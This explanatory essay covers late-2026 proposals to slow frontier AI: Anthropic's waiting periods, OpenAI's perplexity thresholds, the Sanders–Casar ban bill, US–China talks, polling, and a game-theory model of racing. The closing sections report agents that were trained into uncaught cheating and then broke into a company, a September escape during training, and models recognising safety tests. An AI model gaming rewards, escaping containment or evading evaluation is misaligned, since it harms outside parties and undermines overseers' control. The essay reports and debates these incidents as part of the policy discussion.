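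Amodei and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the authorities block dangerous releases. He also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in this way. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research.

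A waiting period limits how often the cycle can repeat. Even if training a model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six rounds a year and a 90-day wait about four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own rule. But a waiting period does not limit how much each model may improve on the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps.

Amodei announced the six-week delay in the same essay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks would use up about a tenth to a quarter of the lead.

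The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of Anthropic's progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that lost six weeks out of a year would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it previously made in 92. Anthropic's other work also continues during the delay. Its shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

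In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. Before crossing the first limit, it would have to show that it could reliably monitor what its model was doing.

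OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ... pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, a model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

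Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

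OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they need rules that also bind their competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei wrote that voluntary action would not be enough and that safety requirements must eventually be mandatory.

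### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. Sanders had already tried to restrict the industry's buildings in March 2026, with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In September he and Casar introduced a bill aimed at the models themselves. Its official summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has five main parts:

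- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models
- a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
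- a foreign policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The prison terms resemble the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation and order dangerous systems off the internet.

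The scope of the ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that the ban applies to a system that merely equals people at many tasks, although many people think of superintelligence as far beyond human ability. Some existing models may already be close to that line. A narrower definition would let companies keep building until they were just below it.

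The pause would last until Congress had funded a new department and the department had hired experts and written its rules, which could take years. The permanent ban is stricter than the one proposed in the October 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift it if scientists and the public were satisfied.

Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on even modest AI rules. The bill never left committee. In a speech reported in December in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders said he would reintroduce it when the new Congress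 met in January. He has called on what he describes as the new Democratic majority to pass it, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI in general. He has also called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it has some bad elements and people have to watch it.

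His government has been more willing to talk to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel doesn't slow AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if a runaway agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing mistook the attack for an American operation.

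In November the two leaders met again in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Without published terms, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers, or whether an officer who approves a machine's target in two seconds counts as involved. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included it in its published account of that meeting.

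Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had clearly defined which decisions humans must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

At the start of December 2026, no American law or international agreement limited the pace of frontier AI. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models two months earlier. Anthropic was waiting until January to resume and had said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay.

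### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys regularly find that most Americans want more caution, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About seven in ten said yes. YouGov mentioned prominent supporters but no opponents, and respondents could take "some kinds" to mean whichever kinds they disliked.

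*Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll that the Future of Life Institute ran and published with the October 2025 statement. Only 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. Another 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions with people who would never accept it. The institute is also a campaign group that chose the poll's wording, and few people would pick an option called "unregulated".

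Gallup's 2025 survey is more informative because its question included a trade-off. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Eighty percent chose this, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But data security is popular in itself, and people who accept slower development may not want a halt.

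According to figures Sanders cited in a column for The Atlantic, 91 percent of Americans think AI needs guardrails, 74 percent distrust the heads of AI companies, and 73 percent fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Almost any rule counts as a guardrail, including those that Amodei and Altman propose, so the first figure is little help in judging whether the public prefers their approach or Sanders's. None of the figures shows whether Americans would still want a pause if China kept developing AI.

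### Why nobody wants to stop first

Rodriguez asks why AI is not slowing down when the public, many politicians and the people building it say they want it to. She answers that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win its customers, investors and researchers. A simple model of two developers shows how this works and what could change it. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer.

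| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if neither is reckless or mistaken, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

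A penalty can change the result. Suppose a developer that races expects to lose k. Racing is then worth 4 − k if the other developer pauses and 1 − k if it doesn't, while pausing is still worth 3 or 0. Once k is greater than 1, pausing is better in both cases. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so with a 50 percent chance of detection the fine has to be above 2. If inspectors would catch only one violation in ten, it has to be above 10. This is why the lack of a verification method was such a serious problem with the 2023 letter, and why so much of MIRI's draft agreement is about finding chips.

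The danger of AI can also change the result, even without a penalty for racing. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. A developer that expects its rival to pause now prefers to pause too, since pausing together is worth 3. One that expects its rival to race still prefers to race. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

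If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Pausing is therefore better when q is more than one half. A needs more trust in each rival when there are more developers. If A has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the pause for everyone by racing, A has to think each is about 87 percent likely to pause for pausing to be better.

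Real companies also face each other repeatedly, which makes a pause easier to sustain. Suppose that in the original game each developer pauses until the other races, and then always races. A developer that breaks the pause gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so keeping the pause is worthwhile if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if a developer that falls behind can respond. Rodriguez argues that automated research could make that impossible. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind, but if its rival's AI could do all AI research, the company that paused might fall several months behind and keep losing ground.

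People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about these numbers. Someone who thinks the danger is small will value racing alone at 4 and want enforcement before trusting anyone. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to commit to the same. If they mean it, racing alone is worth less than 3 to them, and a credible promise from their rivals might be enough without enforcement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it, because a company that planned to race would have reason to say the same thing.

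### Halting or slowing

People who want a halt think that nobody knows how to make much more powerful systems safe, and that the companies can't be left to decide when that problem is solved. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international deal with China. Common Dreams quotes his hope that society could then "catch its breath" and adapt to the technology it already has. Rodriguez argues that a halt need not take anything away, because people could keep using ChatGPT and, she thinks, existing models could still transform science and medicine.

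A halt would delay anything that only better models can do, which might include curing diseases. It could also last much longer than its supporters intend if scientists never agree on what counts as proof of safety.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons to think a pause is undesirable, not infeasible. Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what a few companies, including his own, are willing to accept. But he does not think the outcome is predetermined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it.

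People who favour a slower pace must still choose what to limit. Under a system of checkpoints, a developer may continue until its model shows a dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model before continuing. Rodriguez likes this approach because the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem. But checkpoints rely on tests that models can increasingly recognise, and a model already exists by the time it reaches a checkpoint, so someone could steal it. A speed limit, such as a ceiling on training compute, applies earlier and does not depend on safety tests, but it would hold back harmless models, and more efficient algorithms would gradually weaken it.

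Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that the industry should question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Fithian noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

### China, incumbents and the sceptics

Many opponents of a pause fear that it would let China take the lead. Their argument is strongest against a long halt by American companies alone, since Chinese developers are only months behind. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks and does not apply to a halt that China joins. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says that China is worried about the same risks and that it would be premature to give up on international policy. It is uncertain whether China would join a halt, but the United States has not yet tested this by proposing a limit on frontier training.

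Others fear that rules would protect the leading AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that they can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves. He also complains that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

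The worries about China and incumbents apply to different policies. A limit that stops only the most powerful training runs would hold back the leaders and let everyone else catch up, including start-ups and Chinese companies. An expensive licence required of every developer would do more to protect incumbents. Lawmakers could reduce that protection by exempting smaller models, though a start-up would still have to pay the full cost once its models reached the frontier. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because any regulator powerful enough to stop a large company could also misuse that power.

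Some critics think the danger itself is exaggerated. In the Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing defenders of technology, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that the Hugging Face agents were not acting of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a huge computing budget and a poorly secured environment, with some standard safeguards switched off. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about people who use AI to do harm. They compare the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails.

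Their explanation of the attack is plausible, and suggests better training and security could prevent many such incidents without a general pause. But a test flight normally takes place away from the public, whereas these agents broke into a company that had not agreed to take part. The September escape also happened during training, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls. As they accept, an agent can do damage without a will of its own, and a developer that can't reliably contain its models has a reason to slow down even if superintelligence never arrives.
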